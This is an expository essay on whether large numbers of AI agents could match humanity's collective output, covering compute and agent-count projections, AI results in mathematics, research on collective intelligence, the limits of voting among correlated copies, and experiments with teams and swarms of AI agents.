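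However, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* warns that people tend to give lone geniuses too much credit for progress. Wiles's strategy depended on a link between Fermat's equation and elliptic curves that Gerhard Frey had proposed and Ken Ribet had proved, and Richard Taylor helped him repair the gap in his proof. Mathematics as an institution preserved the problem for more than 350 years, trained the people who worked on it and checked the result.

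Civilisation therefore does at least as well as its best member on the proof, given enough time, and vastly better on the airliner. It is superhuman in many domains, but it does not meet the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires being superhuman in virtually all of them.

The AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture is harder to classify. Evans and colleagues could reasonably count it as another product of civilisation, because the models had learned their mathematics from human writing. But specialists with access to the same literature had not found the proof.

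## The case that machines will match humanity's output

Civilisation owes much of its output to its billions of workers, but each takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and world population grows by less than 1% a year. The number of machine workers would depend on how many chips people build and how much computing power each worker needs. The supply of chips is growing, and the cost of running the same work is falling, far faster than the human population grows. If both trends continue and the machines can do the jobs, they should eventually match humanity's total output.

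### Total brainpower and total computing power

The cryptographer Hal Finney made a simple version of this argument in the Extropians' debate of 1998. He compared the world's total brainpower with its total computing power, which was growing through better chips and a bigger economy. At that rate, he thought, computers would make up most of the combined total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor as computing power reached thousands, millions and then billions of times humanity's brainpower.

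The condition about methods matters a great deal. Write *B* for total brainpower, *M* for total computing power in the same units, and *q* for how well machines use their computing power compared with brains. The total is then

*B* + *qM*

In 1998 *q* was close to zero for most kinds of thinking, so even an enormous *M* would have added little. Finney argues that *M* will grow but only assumes that *q* will catch up.

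Robin Hanson replied that even if total computing power was the right measure, it would double perhaps every two years, which might be too slow for the sudden change Vinge expected. Recent growth has been several times faster. Spending on AI chips has risen much faster than the economy, and AI programs need less computing power each year to get the same result.

### How many workers the chips can run

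Later writers count workers instead of brainpower. The number of AI workers that can run at once is

*N* = *C* / *c*

where *C* is the available computing power and *c* is what one worker needs.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this calculation in 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed that training the model took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Once training ends, the same chips can run the finished model. Davidson estimated that the model needed about 10¹² operations per *token*, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies each writing ten tokens a second.

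Davidson expected the number of copies to rise with each generation. If a new model has ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from ten times as much data, training it takes a hundred times as much computing power, but running it takes only ten times as much per token. The training chips can then run ten times as many copies. On this basis, he projected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

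A newer estimate starts from the supply of chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to work out how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. They would work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so in hours they would equal

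1.9 billion × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 8 billion full-time workers

That is nearly one for every person alive, including children and pensioners. Machines running on chips made by the end of 2027 could therefore match all human work, if we count only hours.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion agents an upper bound. Data centres may open late, and companies will need many of the chips to train new models. If only a fifth of the hardware did paid work, the range for the best models would fall to between 28 million and 140 million full-time workers.

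Hours also don't measure how much anyone would pay for the work. Li and Bye calculated that a fifth of the hardware, running the best models at current prices, would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. This is 2% to 4% of the IMF's forecast of world product for 2026, and all of the hardware would earn roughly 10% to 21%. Prices are falling quickly, so the real sums would probably be lower unless demand grew even faster. By this measure, machines with as many working hours as humanity would still fall well short of its economic output.

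### Ten billion times in ten years

The next step is to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms. They multiply three yearly factors:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. Multiplying these rates and rounding down gives tenfold growth a year, or ten billion-fold over ten years if the rates hold. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people.

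The first factor agrees well with recent data. Epoch AI (2026) found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, although it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled. The second factor looks a little high. Together, the first two factors imply that computing capacity grows 3.75-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. Using 2.6 lowers the yearly total to 7.8 and the ten-year total from ten billion to about 800 million.

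Spending is unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Starting from $100 billion a year, which is less than AI companies already spend, it would reach about $950 trillion, more than seven times the present world product. The ten-billion-fold figure therefore requires either an economy that AI has already made much larger, or faster progress in chips and algorithms to make up for slower growth in spending.

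Genewein and colleagues also give a cautious case in which spending stops growing. Better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold each year, or about a millionfold over ten years. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and a little under $1,000 in ten.

They call the result *cognitive industrialisation*, because AI work would become a cheap commodity, as manufactured goods did. Even if having AI rewrite half a million lines of software in another programming language took a large budget at first, almost anyone could eventually afford it. The cautious case is more robust than most forecasts about superintelligence because it doesn't require AI to become any more capable. It also shows less, because even a million times more AI work would be limited to the kinds of work AI can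 do today.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced AI workers might also need much more computing power each, and that rivals such as cyber attackers and defenders could use up extra capacity against each other. If the computing power per worker, *c*, doubled every year, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would mean only fivefold annual growth in workers. After ten years there would be about ten million times as many workers, instead of ten billion times as many.

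There is some evidence that *c* has been rising. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for AI services from about 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the number of tokens they used grew faster than the price of each token fell. Other researchers have found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell much faster, by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year. Both results can be right if buyers spend the savings on models that think for longer. In that case the number of workers grows more slowly than the fall in token prices suggests, though each worker may be better.

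### AI research and human research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the argument to research. It measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. It estimates that the computing power available to run AIs grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year.

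The tenfold fall in cost is faster than the threefold gain in efficiency that Genewein and colleagues assume. GPT-3.5, for example, cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Some of that fall may reflect competition between sellers, so it is probably an upper estimate of the drop in computing needed.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster. They are comparing annual percentages, since AI effort grows 25-fold a year, which is an increase of 2,400%. Doubling times are a better comparison for compound growth. At these rates, AI research effort doubles in about 11 weeks and human effort in about 18 years, so AI effort is still growing about 80 times faster.

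If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, the growth would have little effect on total research while AI's contribution was small, and a very large one soon afterwards. Suppose AI and people each contribute one unit of research effort. A year later, AI would contribute 25 units and people 1.04, so the total would have grown 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably take less than ten years.

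They think the 25-fold figure may be too low, because it assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies. Developers could instead run smarter models or let each one think for longer. In some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues, so a modest gain in ability might be worth more than a large increase in the number of copies. Improvements made after a model's initial training could add another factor of three, bringing growth to 75-fold.

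They also expect the trends to weaken. Over the next decade they allow for another 10,000-fold increase in the computing power used for the largest training runs and a 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency. Multiplied together, these give a ten-million-fold increase, or about fivefold a year on average.

How far AI is from equality today makes surprisingly little difference to when it catches up. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it would match humanity's in just over two years starting from a thousandth of it, and in a little over four starting from a millionth. The argument is much weaker if AI can't do some essential part of research at all. No number of copies could then replace a human researcher, and the 25-fold growth would apply only to the parts that AI can do.

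### From ten million workers to eight billion

The best recent measure of growth in the number of agents is an estimate of hardware capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all AI chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster because it also depends on how fast chips can read from memory and communicate with one another. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the text so far. Recent chips do this much faster, so they can run more agents than their speed at arithmetic would suggest.

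As a purely hypothetical example, suppose the world had 10 million AI workers, each producing as much as one person. That is about the number of full-time human researchers. If the number of workers multiplies by *g* every year, the time it takes to reach 8 billion is

*t* = ln(8 billion ÷ 10 million) / ln *g* = ln 800 / ln *g*

| Growth per year | Basis | Years to reach 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
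| 1.4-fold | Hanson's two-year doubling | 19.3 |
| 4-fold | Genewein and colleagues, with no growth in spending | 4.8 |
| 4.6-fold | Li, growth in the year to mid-2026 | 4.4 |
| 10-fold | Genewein and colleagues, main estimate | 2.9 |
| 25-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2.1 |

Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold rate to slow. If it lasted one more year and growth then fell to 2.6-fold a year, the same increase would take about 6.4 years. Starting with 1 million workers instead of 10 million would add a year and a half at the 4.6-fold rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

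Once there are millions of machines that can each replace a person, their number is likely to reach billions within a decade or so unless growth slows a great deal. This projection depends mostly on the assumption that each machine produces as much as one person. No present system does so across all kinds of work, and building more chips wouldn't by itself produce one that did. The projection also ignores coordination losses and any shortage of materials, equipment or customers.

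### Copying, speed and shared experience

A machine worker that was only as able as a person would have some advantages that grow with the number of chips.

The first is copying, which spreads the computation used in training over every copy. On Davidson's figures, training GPT-4 took as many operations as writing 30 trillion tokens. That equals 115 days of work per copy if shared among 300,000 copies, and would be a little over one day if shared among 30 million. People have to be trained separately, which takes twenty years each.

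Copying could also make the highest ability more common. Bostrom supposed that a Newton or an Einstein might appear once in every 10 billion people. If developers built one machine of that calibre, all its copies would be equally good. But the copies would also tend to share the same blind spots, so a million of them might produce much less varied ideas than a million people.

The second advantage is speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that AI systems worked at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. But running each AI worker faster leaves hardware for fewer of them. Davidson's 3 million tokens a second could supply 300,000 workers at ten tokens a second or, in principle, 3,000 workers at a thousand. Multiplying the number of slow workers by the speed of the fast ones therefore counts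 the same chips twice.

In practice, a company that wanted a few very fast workers instead of many slower ones would have to give up some total output. A group of chips can fetch a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many conversations, so serving more users together produces more text in total, but each user gets their text more slowly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculated that for one large model and requests of moderate length, the total output of a rack of 72 chips kept rising up to about 870 users at a time.

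Shared experience could be the largest advantage. Ten million copies that each work for one hour accumulate more than 1,100 years of experience. If developers train the next version on records of that work, every new copy can benefit from all of it. People pass on what they learn through teaching and writing, which is slow and loses much of it. The gain is limited because the ten-millionth copy to do a routine job will rarely come across anything new, and someone has to work out which records are worth learning from.

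### Counting words

The hours that agents could work measure only their potential output. Counting the text that machines write is one way to measure what they actually produce.

Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025 could generate between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. The range is wide because a model generates text more slowly when it has to process a long text. Adults speak very roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 640,000 tokens a month, so those chips could probably have generated about as much text as all human speech.

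Actual use was lower. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI providers worldwide processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including both the input to models and their output. If models processed eight input tokens for every one they generated, they generated about 560 million a second, compared with around 2 billion for human speech. The total was growing about tenfold a year, so machine output may have caught up with human speech by the end of 2026.

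Even if it has, that is little evidence that machines match humanity's intellectual output. Much of what people say is small talk, and much of what models write is intermediate reasoning that nobody reads. Counts that include the text models read are even less informative. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and human users for 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen. Token counts also make a system that needs a million tokens to solve a problem look a thousand times more productive than one that solves it with a thousand.

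Counting finished documents is only a little better. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, nearly two for each of the 372 open problems they covered. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them and revised 14 within a day. That is a low rate of correction, but one day is not long to check so many papers. Grossman once asked a specialist in an obscure branch of mathematics how many people could understand her work, and she answered, "Maybe 20 or 30." Machines can easily write more papers in such a field than its specialists have time to read.

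### Counting solved problems

Mathematics offers a better unit of output, the solved problem. Mathematicians usually agree on which problems are open and what would count as a solution, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Mathematics is therefore one of the few fields in which anyone can compare the output of machines with that of a whole profession.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. This was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was presumably the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic,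 proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

The new rate is at least 68 times the average for 1992 to 2025, and 16 times that of the best earlier year. A separate estimate also puts the human rate far below the new one. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, so mathematicians proved or disproved about half of them within a century. At that rate, a list of 100 open problems would lose about one every year and a half. The two lists differ, and people may remember conjectures partly because they stayed open for so long, but no plausible correction would explain a difference this large.

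djbinder found no sign that AI was solving only the problems that happened to suit it. For instance, a computer can search through a huge number of cases for a counterexample without finding any deep new ideas, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count has other limits. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, so part of this output is joint work. How often papers mention a problem measures its fame, and a famous problem may be less useful than an obscure one. The list also leaves out most of what mathematicians do, such as developing theories, explaining results and deciding which questions to ask. AI has entered ordinary mathematical work more gradually. According to Epoch AI, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged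 using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

The list of famous problems also took mathematicians centuries to build up. At a rate of 32 every six months, machines would solve the rest of the top 100 within about a year, though the hardest would probably take longer. Machines could generate more problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao doubts that this would help much. Tao (2026) pointed out that anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but the answer would teach us almost nothing. He compared the shortage of fruitful problems to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. If he is right, the number of solved problems will soon stop being a good measure of mathematical output, because machines will be able to solve good problems faster than anyone can find them.

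## Whether many minds add up to a greater one

Multiplying the output of one machine worker by the number of workers gives their combined output only if they neither help nor hinder one another. People in real groups do both. A committee can take a week to make a decision that one member could have made in an hour, but people working together in a laboratory can also finish a project that none of them could have managed alone.

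Richard Ngo, who proposed the (*t*,*n*)-AGI scale, expected the benefits of many minds working together to outweigh the drawbacks. In a 2020 essay, "AGIs as collectives", he argued that developers would copy any AGI many times to get more work from it, and would let the copies share what they learned. If the copies cooperated, they could do more together than any one of them could alone, and it might then make sense to treat the group as a single AGI. He cited humanity as a precedent, since no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of people managed it by building on one another's knowledge.

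The human precedent is good evidence that groups can accumulate knowledge. It is weaker evidence that numbers alone are enough, because chimpanzees also live in groups and accumulate very little. Something about individual humans let their groups benefit from greater numbers, and an AI system might or might not have it.

### A general factor in small groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general intelligence factor, *g*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then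 played draughts against a computer. In the second study, 152 groups finished with an architectural design problem.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the first study the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and a single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. The next factor accounted for 18%. In the second study the figures were 44% and 20%.

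The 43% sounds more impressive than the 0.28, but they are nearly the same fact. With *k* tasks and an average correlation *r̄*, the first factor accounts for roughly

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄*) / *k*

of the variation, which for five tasks and a correlation of 0.28 is 42%. Five completely unrelated tasks would already give 20%.

The members' own intelligence mattered surprisingly little. Over both studies, *c* had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the cleverest member. It correlated more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no clear difference.

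Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found the support for *c* generally weak, because *c* explained little of the variation on many tasks. In the first study, the 43% is an average of very unequal figures, since *c* accounted for 74% of the variation on a pattern-matching test and 64% on group typing, but only 14% on brainstorming.

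Crede and Howardson also suspected two statistical artefacts. Groups that hardly try do badly at every task, which makes the tasks look related. The data also come from people nested within groups, so scores can move together because of who the members are. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data supported neither explanation.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. The way members worked together predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. But all 22 studies came from the same research team, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) pointed out in *High-performing teams*, and the analysis left out most of the published studies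 with contrary results. In Rowe and colleagues' own experiment with 85 students, two factors fitted the data better than one, though 29 groups are too few to settle the matter.

The proponents' account has also become more complicated. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) returned to 22 studies, with the same number of people and groups as before, and now favour a hierarchy of three factors: memory, attention and reasoning.

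*c* also looks like a weaker predictor than it did at first. In 2010 its correlation with the draughts score was 0.52. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The factor may also depend on how group members communicate. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports that no general factor appeared in an experiment where groups used a text-based tool. By contrast, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a 2014 paper from the proponents' side, reports that the ability to infer other people's mental states predicted *c* equally well online and face to face.

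If *c* is real, it still compares groups only with other groups, so it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member would have alone. We also can't learn much about a billion machines from experiments on five people. The more useful finding is that organisation seems to matter at least as much as individual ability. Copies of one model all have the same ability, so organisation is most of what their developers can vary.

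### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game over the internet against "the World", a team open to anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had 24 hours for a move. Four strong young players recommended moves to the World team, which then voted on what to play. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

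The World played much better than its typical voter could have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers. She and a group of volunteers collected everyone's analysis into a shared tree of possible continuations. This work could be divided because different people could study different replies, but the voters had to choose a single move together, and those who had never looked at the tree counted as much as those who had built it. Late in the game, one participant claimed to have cast many votes for a poor move.

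One game is weak evidence, and Kasparov would have been the favourite against any single opponent too. He also later said that he had read the World's public discussions. The World team was humanity without its best player, whereas humanity's best joint effort at chess in 1999, *H(a)*, was at least as good as Kasparov, because the other players could have let him choose every move. Still, 50,000 people with a day to think and a good place to share their analysis could not make up for his absence.

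### What averaging can do

Votes and averages improve on individuals by cancelling out their errors, so they work only as far as the errors differ. Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error averages zero and has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the group's average is then

(1/*n*²) × [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

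For *m* fully independent judges it would be *σ*²/*m*. The correlated group is therefore worth

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

| Number of judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

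If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a million judges is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, and the first ten judges provide most of the benefit. The million's average still has a typical error about 45% as large as a single judge's. If the judges also share a bias, so that their errors don't average zero, adding more judges doesn't reduce that bias.

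Copies of one model are an extreme case because they have the same training and so the same gaps. Their answers differ only because text generation is partly random or because the copies have read different things. Voting removes their random errors and leaves the rest. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A million copies of that model would probably still get those questions wrong if they voted on the answers.

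Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

None of this limits work that people or machines can divide. If *n* copies each translate a different document, and each translation has a chance *p* of being good, the expected number of good translations is *np*, however correlated the failures are. Correlation changes only how the failures are distributed. Instead of appearing steadily, bad translations may be absent for months and then appear in large numbers when a new kind of document exposes a weakness that every copy shares.

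Search falls somewhere in between. One success is enough if somebody can recognise it, so extra copies help as long as they look in different places.

### When a mixed team beats the best

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known case for variety in 2004. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and solvers try to find a high one. Each solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which it tries in a fixed order. It moves ahead by a step if the value there is higher, and stops when none of its steps helps. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. In a team, each member starts where the last one got stuck.

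A team of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while ten solvers picked at random reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. The gap narrowed to less than one point with teams of twenty.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random team of problem solvers will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals from a big enough pool. The main ones are that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, and that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it. People summarised the theorem as "diversity trumps ability".

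The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The pool contains many copies of each solver, so if it is big enough, the "best individuals" are all copies of one solver, and they all get stuck where it does. The random team eventually contains every kind of solver, and by assumption one of them can always make progress, so the team can't fail. Thompson also found a mistake in the proof, and thought the simulation showed the value of randomness, which programmers already use, more than the value of diversity.

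She is right about the theorem. The simulation is harder to dismiss, since its ten best solvers were all different, but its result depends on the random landscape. On a circle of random values, a solver that has done well on one problem has almost no advantage on another. In a 2019 study, Patrick Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, so that skill carried over between problems. Teams of the best solvers then often did better than teams chosen at random.

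A team of identical copies of the best model is the team that loses in the theorem. But Thompson's objection shows that this result depends heavily on the third assumption. Adding weaker models helps only if they can make progress where the best one is stuck, and perhaps none of them can on the hardest problems.

### Teams of AI agents

Experiments on AI teams have an advantage over those on people, because researchers can give the team and the individual the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 set-ups, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their results at the end. Other teams had a coordinator, direct communication between agents, or both.

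Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The average hides enormous differences between tasks.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

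A question about a company's finances is easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory filings, another the news, and a third can look at operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. By contrast, making a stone wall in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget.

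The researchers also found that extra agents usually hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This may be due as much to the tests as to the teams. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can improve by only a ninth, while coordinating with others can still lower its success rate. Most of today's models would start well above 45% on these tasks, so harder tasks would test teams more fairly.

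They also report that teams whose members worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination errors, while the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. When one agent summarises a document for another, the summary may lose information about the document but can't add any. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses this argument to predict that a single agent that made perfect use of everything it read would be at least as efficient as a team with the same reasoning budget. In the paper's tests, single agents matched or beat teams, and many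 of the previously reported advantages of teams seemed to come from unequal budgets.

Tran and Kiela acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that real agents don't make perfect use of a long text. An agent that has read a thousand pages may overlook the one sentence it needs, while a colleague that has read only ten might notice it. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens, or when the teams have more computing power. Both conditions are common in large projects.

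### Faster, but at a price

A team may finish a job sooner than a single worker even when it is less efficient. If the parts of the job are independent, the total time depends on the slowest worker, not the sum of all the parts, as *SquidAgent* (2026) points out. A hundred agents can finish a hundred independent one-hour jobs in one hour. If each job needs the result of the previous one, they take a hundred hours, with 99 agents idle at any time.

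Most projects mix work that can be done in parallel with work that must be done in sequence. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a project as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. It scores a swarm, meaning a large team of agents, on both the share of steps it completes and the best single result it finds. These scores can diverge because a swarm may explore thousands of shallow possibilities and still miss a result at the end of one long chain of steps.

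The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the price of speed in "Swarm scaling", one of the studies that Genewein and colleagues cite in their discussion of collectives. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so in theory the swarm could finish in half the time. More generally, using *n* agents is worth

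*n*^*λ*

times as many tokens from one agent. Ord found that ten times as many agents were worth three to five times as much, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use the same formula for human researchers, and call the loss "stepping on toes".

If the formula held for very large swarms, a million agents would be worth between 1,000 and 16,000 times as much as one, and eight billion between about 90,000 and 9 million times as much. These multiples are far smaller than the number of agents, but they are still very large. Ord had hoped for a lower *λ*, because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. The pattern was measured on small swarms, though, and may well not hold for eight billion agents.

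*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) is more sceptical. Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they add much less as problems get harder, and that the gains may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Ord's formula does not contradict this, because a single agent's performance may level off as it uses more tokens, and then even a thousand times as many tokens would change little.

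In a 2024 study that Genewein and colleagues also cite, Chen Qian and colleagues found earlier evidence of levelling off. They linked more than a thousand agents, and as the network grew, the quality of the results rose slowly, then quickly, and then hardly at all.

The best-known success of a large swarm is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company solved a famous problem about whether solutions to these equations can break down, using around 10,000 agents, according to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). The result is an impressive counterexample to the idea that swarms are good only for routine work, but it doesn't show how much the swarm's size contributed. A hundred agents, or one with more time, might have found the proof too.

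Writing code is easy to divide among many agents, but making thousands of pieces fit together is not. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the software company Cursor had a swarm write a web browser from scratch. This proved that a swarm could do it, but the browser fell far short of a polished product.

Some of these weaknesses may come from how people organised the teams. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that getting agents to work together would take careful design, like building a company, but now thinks he was wrong because newer models can organise the work themselves. Most of the 2025 experiments imposed a fixed structure, whether or not it suited the task. A model that could choose would presumably have assigned the Minecraft wall to one agent.

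Machines may also avoid some of the coordination problems that slow large human organisations. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a firm would need fewer layers of management. That would make coordination easier, but a problem with no separate parts still couldn't be split among many workers.

### A swarm that found more than its members

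The clearest case of a team doing what individuals did not comes from physics. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, used up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to study an exotic state of electrons that might be useful in quantum computers. Disrupting this state takes only a small amount of energy, known as the gap, so the agents searched for theoretical materials with a larger gap. They had no leader or assigned roles, but shared ideas and results on a message board, and a separate program checked every candidate.

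The best swarms enlarged the gap of one starting material by a factor of 10.8 and that of another by a factor of 16.3. Six agents working alone enlarged the first material's gap by factors of between 1.1 and 3.2. On the second material, three of the six found nothing that passed the checks, and the others reached factors of 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5.

In one 18-agent swarm, an agent enlarged the gap 1.3-fold by adjusting the amplitude of the electrons' wave pattern. Another reached 2.4 by adding certain changes to the wave's phase (how far along its cycle it is at each point). A third reached 2.9 by combining the useful terms that six agents had found, then pushed those terms as far as the rules allowed and refined the result to 10.56. Large gains required changing amplitude and phase together, which the swarm did in 45% of its trials and the isolated agents did in fewer than 1%.

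Zhang and colleagues also credit the swarm with a broader search, because it tried 38 strategies in the first two hours while two isolated agents tried 6 between them. But that is about two strategies per agent in the swarm and three per isolated agent, so the swarm's breadth came from its size. Communication added the ability to combine the pieces.

Each agent in a swarm used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but the larger swarms used several times as many in total. Six isolated attempts are also a small sample to compare with 18 or 48 agents, since the best of 48 isolated attempts would probably beat the best of six. The difference on the first material is probably too large to be luck. That is less certain for the second, where one isolated agent reached 11.5.

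### From quantity to quality

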